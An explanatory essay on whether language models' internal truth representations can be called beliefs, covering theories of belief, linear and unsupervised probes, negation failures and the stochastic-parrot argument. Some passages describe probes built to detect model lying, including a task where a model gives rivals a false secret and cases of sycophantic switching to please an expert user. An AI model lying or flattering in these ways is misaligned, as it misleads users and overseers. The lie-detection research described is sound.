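# Can a language model's internal representation of a proposition be called a belief?

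## Propositions, beliefs and the inside of a language model

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. While a model processes a sentence, it computes many thousands of numbers, and researchers can often tell from those numbers whether the sentence is likely to be true. Some of them call the patterns they find in the numbers beliefs. Whether the word fits depends on both what happens inside the model and what a belief is.

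In an invented but typical case, a researcher feeds a model the sentence "Paris is in France", records the numbers from one stage of the computation, and passes them to a probe, a small separate classifier the researcher has trained on other true and false sentences. The probe returns 0.97 on a scale where 1 means true. The researcher then writes that the model believes that Paris is in France.

Published work also treats probe results as evidence of belief. A post on the forum LessWrong, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, uses probes on a model's internal numbers to measure belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught models invented facts, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), and checked whether probes would classify them as true. When the probes did, the researchers took this to suggest that the model "genuinely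 believes" the invented facts. Their verdict also rested on tests of whether the model used the facts in related tasks and held on to them when challenged.

### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two operations at each layer. First, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a small neural network transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next. Given "New Orleans is in", a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To produce a longer text, the program picks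 a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the computation again.

Much of the later argument depends on the distinction between a model's weights and its activations. Weights are the strengths of the connections in the network. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever text the model processes. Activations are the values the model computes at each layer for a particular text, so they vary with the text. The probe in the Paris case took only activations as input, not the weights or the sentence itself.

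Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages from a collection of text that often contains trillions of words. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability it gives the actual next token. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the resulting model continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on sample prompts with suitable responses and then on people's rankings of different responses, which favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

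Pre-training rewards good prediction, whether or not the text is true. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model's activations might still track truth, because the goal of a process does not determine how a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth on some matters because it helps them reproduce. Similarly, a model might predict what people write better if it keeps track of which sentences are true. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a live hypothesis and leave open whether it holds for any model.

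### Propositions, attitudes and credences

"Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" share no words, yet they mean the same thing. Philosophers call this shared meaning a proposition. Propositions are true or false, and they are what people believe. Someone who says a model believes that Paris is in France is therefore claiming more than that the model responds in a certain way to a certain string of English words.

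Some authors write "validity" where they mean the truth of a proposition. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) quotes a psychological definition of belief that mentions accepting the "truth, reality, or validity" of something, and *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) imagines an observer who knows the "validity" of statements about what others believe. Logicians use the word only for arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion has to be true whenever its premises are, so "All French cities are on Mars; Paris is a French city; therefore Paris is on Mars" is valid even though its conclusion is false. The ambiguity matters in research on language models because a researcher who reports a "validity" signal could mean either logical validity or truth. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that in the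 activations of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the difference between "valid" and "invalid" verdicts ran parallel to the difference between "true" and "false" ones.

A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) divides it into a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life." Someone else might fear, doubt or believe the same proposition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that understanding an AI system requires knowing both the proposition and the attitude. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in the system, the proposition could be that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even when the proposition is known, it matters a great deal whether the system has it as a goal,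 takes it to be true, or is only supposing it to see what would follow.

Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which range from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. On the usual account, they should be willing to pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is. High credence may not be enough for belief. Many people find that someone with one ticket in a huge lottery can have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the matter as open.

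The probe's 0.97 mainly measures how firmly a separately trained classifier sorts these activations into its "true" class, so it can't simply be read as the model's credence that Paris is in France. The model's own output probabilities don't directly give such credences either, because they are probabilities of next tokens, such as "Louisiana". Deriving a credence in the proposition that New Orleans is in Louisiana takes a further step, and Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that nobody has a reliable way to take it.

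The candidates can also conflict. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked four of them in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B: the confidence stated in the model's replies, the probability of its answer's tokens, a probe reading, and the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true. When the user simply asked again, stated confidence fell, the token probabilities often rose, the probe reading rose, and the probability of "true" barely changed. The four can hardly all be the model's credence, and perhaps none of them is.

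### Active and stored belief

Most of what a person believes is not on their mind at any given moment. In the encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom comes to him. When it does, he believes it occurrently. The rest of the time he believes it only dispositionally, which means roughly that the belief is stored and would become active if something prompted it.

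Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes, if a network has any, would be in its activations, and dispositional ones would be in its weights. Chalmers believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep, and a model that is processing no text is in a comparable position, because it still has its weights but has no activations. On this mapping, the 0.97 concerns at most an occurrent state that was present while the model processed that sentence. Further inference is needed to establish what the weights store about Paris.

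Slocum and colleagues' experiments show why this matters. They introduced false facts to models in several ways, including writing the fact into the instructions that precede a conversation, which leaves the weights unchanged, and training the model further on some 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, which changes them. Models of both kinds used the fact in related tasks. But under challenge, for example when a second model argued against the fact over several turns, the instructed models often gave it up, while the retrained ones mostly kept it unless it was as implausible as an inverse-cube law of gravity. Measuring activations only during an easy question could have missed this difference. Still, the mapping is only rough, because a sentence from earlier in a conversation remains available to the model for as long as the conversation lasts without being stored in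 the weights.

### Three theories of belief

Representationalism holds that to believe something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right role, which includes being available for reasoning and deciding what to do. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's estimate, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view, though they disagree about what makes something a representation.

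For dispositionalists, to believe that Paris is in France is to be disposed to act and react accordingly, for example to agree when somebody says so, to be surprised by a map that puts Paris in Spain, and to rely on it when booking a train. Inner machinery matters only insofar as it produces these dispositions. Some versions of dispositionalism also count dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of confidence. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls these versions "wide" and the others "narrow".

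According to interpretationism, the view of Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has the beliefs attributed to it by the interpretation that best makes rational sense of its behaviour. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks provisions, for example, the belief that a hurricane may be coming makes sense of what she does. Dennett holds that having this belief consists of nothing more than fitting such a pattern.

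A probe's reading is fairly direct evidence for a representationalist, who thinks belief requires an inner state of the kind that probes look for. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist would rather look at what the model does with the information, and could decide whether it has a belief without examining its internals. Herrmann and Levinstein examine the internals for a practical reason. Bets can reveal a person's credences, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money, whereas all of its activations can be inspected. Their point that behavioural evidence is thin is now somewhat weaker, because models also carry out tasks with tools, and Slocum and colleagues used such tasks as tests.

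### Four claims about one reading

In the Paris case the word "believes" can carry any of four claims:

1. The truth of "Paris is in France" can be decoded from the model's activations.
2. The model represents "Paris is in France" as true.
3. The model believes that Paris is in France.
4. The model has a mind.

An observer can decode information from something that doesn't know it, as a forester does when reading a tree's age from its rings. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the same point about models, arguing that people may learn about the world from one simply because it stores the information, without its internal states being states of knowledge. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe establishes only a correlation, so the information it finds in the activations could have no effect on what the model writes.

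Representing a sentence as true requires more than representing the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and these tags help determine the output. Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, and they use grammar to illustrate a possible test. Suppose a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and a probe classifies the activations as "plural". Researchers then shift the activations towards "singular" without changing anything else. If the model now produces the correct verb, Millière and Buckner count this as defeasible evidence that it had misrepresented the subject.

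A decodable signal can also track something other than truth. Tran trained a probe on the model's first answers to trivia questions, to predict which were correct, and left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. If the probe tracked truth, its score should have risen only when the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. With Qwen2.5-7B, the score also rose when the model repeated a wrong answer, on 79 of 80 questions, which suggests that the probe tracked the answer the model was sticking to. A second model supported this finding, but on four others it did not hold up for questions outside the probe's training set. Tran varied what the user said but never altered the activations to see how the answers would change, so the evidence about the probe is correlational. Tran also makes no claim about psychological states. Still, the Qwen result shows that a probe can pick out correct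 answers in training and track something else later.

Even the best-supported signals leave room for doubt about what they mark. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with most of the examples in their training data. By that description, a model would mark a widespread falsehood the same way as a fact. The model could then be said to represent the falsehood as true, or to represent correctly that people often write it.

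To count as a belief, a representation must also involve the right attitude. *Are language models rational?* grants for the sake of argument that models represent the world, but asks whether any of those representations meet the minimum for belief, since even minds that have beliefs have many representations that aren't beliefs. A state that marks "Paris is in France" as true might instead be part of a supposition or a story. Whether a state is judged to be a belief tends to depend on the theory of belief being used. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found "belief-like" representations in large models and concluded that models can have propositional attitudes under some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, a form of the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects.

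The claims also do not form a simple sequence in which each requires the one before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Many people would say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is in his head. A dispositionalist can therefore accept that Rudolfo has this belief even if he has no internal representation of the proposition.

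Philosophers usually count beliefs as mental states, which only something with a mind can have. Chalmers regards it as highly controversial whether AI systems have minds, so he proposes a broader class of "generalized" attitudes that do not require one. Even a thermostat, which registers 60 degrees and aims at 70, would qualify. Others use the word "belief" in a deflationary sense that does not imply a mind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, ascribes beliefs to AI systems but declines to ascribe "mind" or "consciousness".

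Writers differ on which mental features to attribute to language models. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) accepts that the models have robust internal representations, leaves open whether they have robust dispositions to act, and finds the evidence about minds inconclusive. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also accepts rich internal representations, but denies that the models have unified beliefs or conscious experience. It would allow the word "belief" only for a carefully specified functional role.

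## How probes separate true statements from false ones

A probe like the one in the Paris case is usually a short formula with one adjustable number for every number in the activation vector. A researcher trains the probe by searching for values of these adjustable numbers that give true statements high scores and false statements low ones. This training does not change the language model.

### Training a linear probe

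Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe. They start with statements whose truth value they know, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each true one 1 and each false one 0. They run every statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, over the full stop. Because attention only carries information forwards, the full stop is the one place where the vector can reflect the entire sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, that vector has 4,096 numbers. The researchers then subtract the average of all the training vectors from each one, which centres the data on zero. If h is a centred vector, the probe computes

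p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is a vector with one adjustable number for each number in h. The product w · h multiplies each number in h by its counterpart in w and adds the results. The function σ maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1, so that a sum of 0 becomes 0.5, large positive sums come close to 1 and large negative ones close to 0. Training adjusts w to reduce a loss, a measure of error, which is −log p for a true statement and −log(1 − p) for a false one. The loss grows steeply as p approaches 0 for a true statement or 1 for a false one. Since p depends only on how far h lies along w, researchers call w a truth direction.

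Take a made-up model with only two activations per statement, and six statements whose average is (3, 1.5):

| Statement | Activations | Centred (h) | w · h after one step | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (4, 1) | (1, −0.5) | 0.875 | 0.71 |
| Rome is in Italy (true) | (5, 3) | (2, 1.5) | 2.375 | 0.91 |
| Lima is in Peru (true) | (6, 2) | (3, 0.5) | 3.125 | 0.96 |
| Paris is in Peru (false) | (1, 2) | (−2, 0.5) | −1.875 | 0.13 |
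| Rome is in France (false) | (2, 0) | (−1, −1.5) | −1.375 | 0.20 |
| Lima is in Italy (false) | (0, 1) | (−3, −0.5) | −3.125 | 0.04 |

Training begins with w = (0, 0), so p = 0.5 for every statement. Each step adds to w the average of (label − p) × h over the six statements, because that change reduces the loss fastest. In the first step, label − p is 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, and the average is (1, 0.25). With this as the new w, the probe already puts all six statements on the correct side of 0.5.

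Multiplying w by four, to (4, 1), doesn't change its direction or how the probe sorts statements, but it raises the score for "Paris is in France" from 0.71 to 0.97. Further training also lengthens w whenever some direction separates the examples perfectly, so a score of 0.97 may partly reflect how long the probe was trained.

### The difference of means

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, skip the gradual adjustment. They average the vectors of the true statements (μ₊) and of the false ones (μ₋), and take the line from one average to the other as the truth direction:

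θ = μ₊ − μ₋, and p = σ(θ · h)

In the example the averages are (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), so θ is (4, 1). The gradual method starts out in the same direction, but with more training it turns towards (1, 0) and ends up ignoring the second activation. This happens because the formula gives 0.5 wherever w · h is 0, so the line dividing "true" from "false" has to pass through the centre of the data, and of all such lines the one for (1, 0) stays farthest from the nearest statements. Both probes sort the six statements perfectly but find different truth directions. Marks and Tegmark prefer the difference of means because the gradual method can tilt away from the real truth direction to avoid interference from an unrelated feature. When they test on the same kind of data as they trained on, they use a corrected formula, σ(θ · Σ⁻¹h), where Σ records how the activations vary together within the true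 group and within the false group.

"The Geometry of Truth" reports tests of probes on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The datasets held simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"), along with negations and combinations of some of them. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations as true or false. The two sets of statements share no obvious feature that a probe could use, apart from truth.

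Two results from Marks and Tegmark suggest that probes for truth do not only detect how probable a sentence is as text. First, probable statements are often false when they are negated. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Across the negated statements about translations, probability and truth had a correlation of −0.89. Second, they trained probes to separate probable from improbable text with no factual content. On datasets where probable statements tend to be false, these probes did worse than chance at separating true statements from false ones.

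A probe could also be detecting wording instead of truth. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on only the letters and words of the same statements, with no access to any model. It scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on the number comparisons because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer, so a probe's success within those sets is very weak evidence that it detects truth. But when Garg trained the classifier on number comparisons and tested it on translations, it scored 0.49, which is chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same test, and this transfer between datasets is the evidence for a truth direction.

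### Finding a direction without labels

All these probes need someone to label which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant for questions whose answers people might not know. It relies on the logical fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

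The method turns each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No". It records the model's activations for both. One obvious difference between the two vectors is the final word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and the average "No" vector from all the "No" vectors. They then train a linear probe that gives each text a probability, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by reducing the sum of two losses:

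consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities the probe gives to a statement and its negation add up to 1. A useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything meets this condition, so the confidence loss is also needed. It is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but only 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. The confidence loss is not enough alone either, because it is zero for a probe that gives 0 to everything, whereas the consistency loss for that probe is 1.

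Neither loss depends on which statements are true. Reversing all the answers of a consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe with both assignments and kept the higher accuracy, which therefore couldn't fall below 50%. The confidence loss also pushes the two probabilities in every pair towards 0 and 1. If a model were 60% sure of something, the probe would still learn to output 99%, so its outputs can't be credences.

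Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning. They excluded one model from the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. On the other five, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that researchers could find out what a model represents as true regardless of what it writes.

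### The word "not"

In another early method, described in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network, rather than a linear formula, on activations from the model OPT-6.7b. Their 6,084 labelled statements covered six topics. They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and it was accurate enough to suggest that it had found a pattern that held across topics.

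Levinstein and Herrmann, who later wrote *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, rebuilt the method on the larger LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). On scientific facts, a topic absent from the training data, the probes' accuracy was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. When they added "not" to the statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. They then trained new probes on every affirmative dataset, including the facts whose negations were in the test, plus 550 negated statements about companies, but accuracy rose only to between 53% and 60%. The pattern was similar, though the drop was smaller, when they swapped the topics and tested on companies.

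A probe that had found nothing useful would score about 50% on the negated facts. A score of 37% requires a feature that gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature could be "close association", such as the association between Beijing and China or Paris and France. If the first activation in the worked example measured association, "Paris is not in France" would land far to the right, among the true statements, and both probes would classify it as true.

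CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs made of a simple statement and its negation. Its losses were close to zero, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", and at the last layer it gave affirmative statements an average of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. Subtracting the average activation of each group was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that even where the subtraction works, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

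Later work suggests that researchers can mostly fix the problem negation causes for truth probes. Poulis and colleagues measured it with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one. They trained a probe on affirmative city statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, but by the middle layers they separated true from false well for both kinds. The model seems to register something like association first and work out the effect of "not" later. This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they read layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their older model,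 non-linear probe and messier data may all have contributed.

Including negations in the training data also helps. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one direction on Qwen3-32B, using 354 statements in each of four sets: city locations, Spanish translations, and the negations of both. It then applied the direction, unchanged, to 200 new statements in each of 15 models, and the AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold that classified 1% of the false statements as true, the direction typically identified only half of the true ones.

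### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that a probe may detect a property that merely accompanies truth, a problem that is harder to fix with better data. To train or test a probe, researchers need statements that they can label with certainty and that the model could have learned. This excludes "France is hexagonal" and "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." The true statements that remain are also widely accepted, easy to verify online, printed in textbooks and socially acceptable to assert. A probe that detected any of these properties would score as well as one that detected truth. If some of the labels repeat popular errors, a probe that detected popular belief would score higher. Marks and Tegmark concede that their own work, which uses simple, uncontroversial statements, can't separate truth from "commonly believed"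 or "verifiable".

Consistency doesn't settle the matter either. Let x be a statement and P any property it might have, such as being commonly believed. Then for every assignment of probabilities,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not-x or not-P(x)) = 1

simply because the second claim is the negation of the first. So a probe could track "true and commonly believed" on one side and "false or not commonly believed" on the other, and be perfectly consistent.

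This proof needs a rather strange probe that applies different rules to affirmative and negated statements. Suppose instead that the probe scored every sentence, negated or not, for being both true and commonly believed. An obscure truth and its negation would both get low scores, so the consistency loss would be high, and a dataset with enough obscure facts could rule the probe out. But a probe that scored sentences only for being commonly believed would still have a low consistency loss, at least on matters where most people have a view. If most people accept a misconception, they reject its negation, so the two scores still add up to 1.

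In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a small task in which a model had to report a secret truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. In the ally cases, the true answer is also the answer the task calls for, so a researcher who trains a probe on those cases alone cannot tell which of the two the probe detects. In several models, such a probe ranked the rival cases almost perfectly backwards. When Jayabahu added rival cases, labelled with the truth, to the training data, the new probe ranked the rival cases perfectly.

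Researchers can separate truth from popularity in the same way, by picking statements on which the two differ. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples whose truth value is obvious, such as the false "The Renaissance began in Japan", and then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury." As training went on, the models alternated between labelling statements by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. The experiment didn't test a probe, only how models label statements in a prompt, but it suggests that the worry about probes tracking popularity instead of truth is practical as well as philosophical. Each test of this kind rules out one property that a probe might track instead of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this, but reply that nobody can rule out every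 such property and still have reliably labelled statements.

### Statements that are neither true nor false for the model

A probe with two outcomes has to label every statement true or false, even those the model has no information about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trace this to three assumptions they think are mistaken.

One doubtful assumption behind these probes is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so whatever isn't true must be false. Another is that the researchers' labels match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that has never come across Bissau has no grounds for treating it as false. A score of 0.5 on such a sentence is ambiguous, since it could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't read the vector. A third doubtful assumption is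 that the last token always carries the truth signal. "The city of Riga is in" has no truth value until "Latvia" is added, and the signal may be strongest at that word.

They propose three categories instead. A statement is true for the model if what the model retained from training supports it above some threshold, false if that supports its negation above a threshold, and neither if support for both falls short. For examples of the third category, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their other statements were about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and about half of these were negated. They ran all the statements through 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

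Standard two-way probes often confidently classified the invented cases as true or false, even with an added step that let them abstain. In some settings they did worse than just asking the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method trains three linear classifiers, each of which separates one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. It finds the most informative tokens in the sentence and combines the three scores into probabilities. This method did better than the two-way probes and transferred better between the three topics. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were also far from opposite. Their effective dimension was 1.93, close to the maximum of 2, whereas opposite directions would lie on one line and have an effective dimension of 1.

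A low reading on a truth probe is weak evidence that the model represents a statement as false, and a high reading might come from a statement about a town that doesn't exist. It is less clear whether Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third category, "neither", captures what a model doesn't know, as they intend. Every "neither" statement contains made-up names, so a classifier for unfamiliar names would do just as well on these statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's problem therefore arises here too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad themselves say that using invented statements this way needs further validation.

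### How far the directions reach

Results on whether probes transfer conflict less than they seem to, because researchers have tested different models on different tasks. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), true and false statements separated clearly at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, but in the older Llama-2-7B they separated clearly only for Spanish translations. Orgad and colleagues, as summarised in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), found that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail between dissimilar ones, and concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

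Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and narrow truth directions. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. A linear probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but failed on what they call sycophantic lying (AUROC of about 0.55). To produce such cases, they asked the model a science question, asked it again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a different answer, and kept the cases where the model switched.

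Calling this lying assumes that the model still represents its first answer as true. Perhaps the expert's opinion changed that representation, in which case there may have been no lie to detect. Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all the domains, and it did well on every one, which they take as proof that a general direction exists. The probe's direction does work in every domain, but it could be a sum of several narrow directions that each work in their own domain. Only interventions could show which of these directions the model uses.

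Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions are reliable mainly when the answer is something the model has memorised. They compared simple statements about cities with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and with arithmetic, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". For the counting and arithmetic statements, a usable direction appeared only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred poorly to statements that took a few steps to check. Instructing the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions, and could improve transfer between tasks that need only recall.

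Some apparent failures come from how researchers word the question. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models assess proposed answers to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. A linear probe trained while the model was answering "Is the proposed answer correct?" had an AUROC of 0.815. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for the same proposed answers. The researchers compared activations for the same answer under different instructions, found a few directions, typically eight, along which they differed, and removed those from the probe. Its AUROC on the negated question rose to 0.802. At least part of the difficulty with negation therefore arises because a probe's output can depend on which word the model is about to produce as well as on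 whether the answer is correct.

Models' own free-form answers are a harder test, and the most important one for catching errors in practice. A probe can do well on one set of answers by using clues such as their length. To prevent this, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers got each word equally often, so neither the answer nor the word alone could show whether they matched. They trained on trivia questions with three small models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, then tested on two datasets not used in training. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.74 on one and between 0.57 and 0.68 on the other, which asks about obscure people and things. Ordinary probes scored lower in five of the six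 comparisons.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that models carry a signal of correctness that transfers from one dataset to another. The statistics support this, and larger models might show a stronger signal. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.57 ranks a correct answer above a wrong one only 57% of the time, which is far too rarely to establish what a model represents about any particular answer.

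## Whether such a state is about the world or only about text

A forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the rings don't represent age for the tree, because nothing in the tree uses the number of rings. If the tree grows two rings in one year, the forester may get its age wrong, but there is no error in the tree itself. The activations that a truth probe reads could likewise be useful to a researcher without representing anything for the model.

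### From information to representation

Information has an exact definition here. Let Z be whether a statement is true and h the model's activations. The information h carries about Z is the amount by which learning h reduces uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a statement is true, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations h are known. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). If half the statements in a set are true, H(Z) is 1 bit. So if a probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits on a large set of new statements like these, the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits of information about truth.

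Unlike representation, the amount of information two things carry about each other is symmetrical. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets. The streets carry exactly as much information about the map, but they don't represent it. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, without representing that. Yetman adds that the system must be able to exploit the information in a way that fits its content, so someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk isn't using it as a map.

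Harding gives three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher edits the activations so that probes for the property become less certain while probes for other properties are unaffected. The model's output should then get worse in a way that fits the property. For instance, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If it was using information about singular and plural, removing that information should push both towards 50%. A switch from "is" to "was" wouldn't count, because "was" is also singular.

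To test for misrepresentation, a researcher corrects the activations and sees whether the output improves, as Millière and Buckner illustrate with singular and plural verbs. In Harding's example, BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If shifting the activations towards "noun" raises the probability BERT assigns to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

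The test requires a task that the model can do better or worse at, and for truth the result can depend on which task the researcher picks. Suppose a model's activations mark a popular misconception as true, and a researcher changes them to mark it as false. If the task is to answer questions correctly, the output improves, so the original state was a misrepresentation. If the task is to predict what people write, the output may well get worse, in which case the original state wasn't a misrepresentation. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* similarly objects that a theory of representation should explain how a system can be wrong by its own standard, and that a model that predicts the next token well doesn't seem to be wrong about anything by that standard. Harding accepts that representation in this sense is relative to a task, and deliberately leaves aside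 whether it is about the world.

### The argument that models only predict words

Levinstein and Herrmann discuss two well-known sceptical passages. One is by Emily Bender and colleagues, who called language models "stochastic parrots", and the other is by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a model only for predicting the next token.
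2. So the mechanisms inside the model track only which words tend to follow which.
3. Mechanisms of that kind are not sensitive to whether the words are true.
4. A state that isn't sensitive to truth can't be a belief about the world.

Shanahan accepts that a model stores knowledge the way an encyclopedia does. But someone who says Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda is using a figure of speech.

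Levinstein and Herrmann reject the step from 1 to 2. The goal of training doesn't determine how a model achieves it, just as natural selection for survival and reproduction didn't prevent humans from gaining knowledge. An investor who cares only about profit, for example, needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn it.

This shows that the argument is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves say that accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some situations, and that in some it is better to have no beliefs at all. Whether next-token prediction is such a situation is largely an empirical question. They also leave open whether a state that helps with prediction can be true or false.

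### Whether text can connect a model to the world

Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller raised a different objection in 2020, which doesn't depend on the training goal. They argued that a model trained on text has access only to the form of language, meaning the words and their arrangement, and that form alone doesn't determine what words refer to. In their thought experiment, as described in *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* by Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein, a hyperintelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the two people who exchange messages over it. Then one of the islanders invents a catapult and writes about it. According to the objection, the octopus can't know what the messages are about, because it has never encountered anything on land. If the same is true of language models, a state that responds to "Paris is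 in France" means at most that these words go together.

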